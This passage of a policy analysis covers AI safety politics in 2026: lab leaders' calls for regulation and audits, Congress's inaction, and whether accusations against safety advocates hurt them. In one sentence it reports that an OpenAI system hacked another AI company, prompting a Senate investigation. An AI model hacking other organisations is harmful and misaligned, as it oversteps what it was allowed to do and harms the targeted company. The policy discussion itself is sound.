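On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. On 30 November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside laboratories and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. The same day Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with laboratories proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

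Members of Congress had meanwhile proposed a ban on superintelligence. California's SB 53 was in force, and other state safety laws were due to follow.

This was a remarkable recovery for a movement that had lost its place on the Paris agenda 21 months earlier, though it had not yet led to legislation in Washington. VandeHei and Allen observe that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord that the laboratories had signed at the White House. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

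Congress's inaction is weak evidence that it disliked safety advocates. Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has also repeatedly stalled, even though its supporters include bereaved parents, who are rarely accused of arrogance. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but there was little follow-up. When asked about AI, the Republican senator Rick Scott questioned whether Congress had even passed a budget.

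### What brought them about

Incidents and more capable models best explain the timing of these gains. As Senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after its system hacked another AI company. Axios reported in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and Amodei confirmed that his company had delayed training its next model by six weeks. Ó hÉigeartaigh had written after Paris that a major security incident might make governments take AI's risks more seriously. He made that prediction before the events, so it deserves more weight than explanations offered afterwards.

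Public opinion probably helped, especially with Democrats. Senator Chris Murphy told Axios that his party should make an issue of data centers and the AI industry's political money, and protect workers and children. That agenda owes more to unions and parents than to people who worry about extinction. Republican leaders reacted differently to the same public. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", and the Speaker of the House largely deferred to him. The LessWrong reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* had predicted roughly this once voters noticed AI, regardless of how advocates behaved. But Republicans were not united. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and another Republican, John Kennedy, planned to propose a kill-switch requirement.

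The case for better relations rests mainly on the coalition of 2026. The Associated Press called the event where Sanders and Bannon spoke a notable exception to the partisan divide, and a senator who wants to break with his party can do so more easily if people he trusts have done it first. Unions had also helped to pass SB 53. But the coalition can hardly explain why the laboratory heads changed their position. Its organisers had kept the industry out, and Amodei published his first essay three days before the Washington assembly. Burnham's call fits a longer British pattern. In 2025, just after the government he served in had removed "safety" from its institute's name, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs".

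One can still argue that the accusations did serious harm, since nobody knows how much more advocates would have won without them. A bad reputation makes advocates' proposals easier to reject. Sacks could answer a detailed plan for audits with the words "regulatory capture", and Karpf and Noah, who both want regulation, spent much of their effort warning readers about the people proposing it. Officials may also accept the advocates' ideas but prefer to hear them from somebody else.

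However, the accusations grew louder during 2026 while laboratory heads, several senators and a British prime minister moved closer to what safety advocates had been asking for. That is hard to reconcile with a large effect on the advocates' political standing. The most common accusation, raised by Sacks, Vance, Karpf and Noah, concerned who would profit from the rules. Better manners toward ethics researchers or unions could not answer it. Safety groups would answer it better by disclosing their donors' stakes in AI companies and by sometimes supporting rules that those companies oppose.
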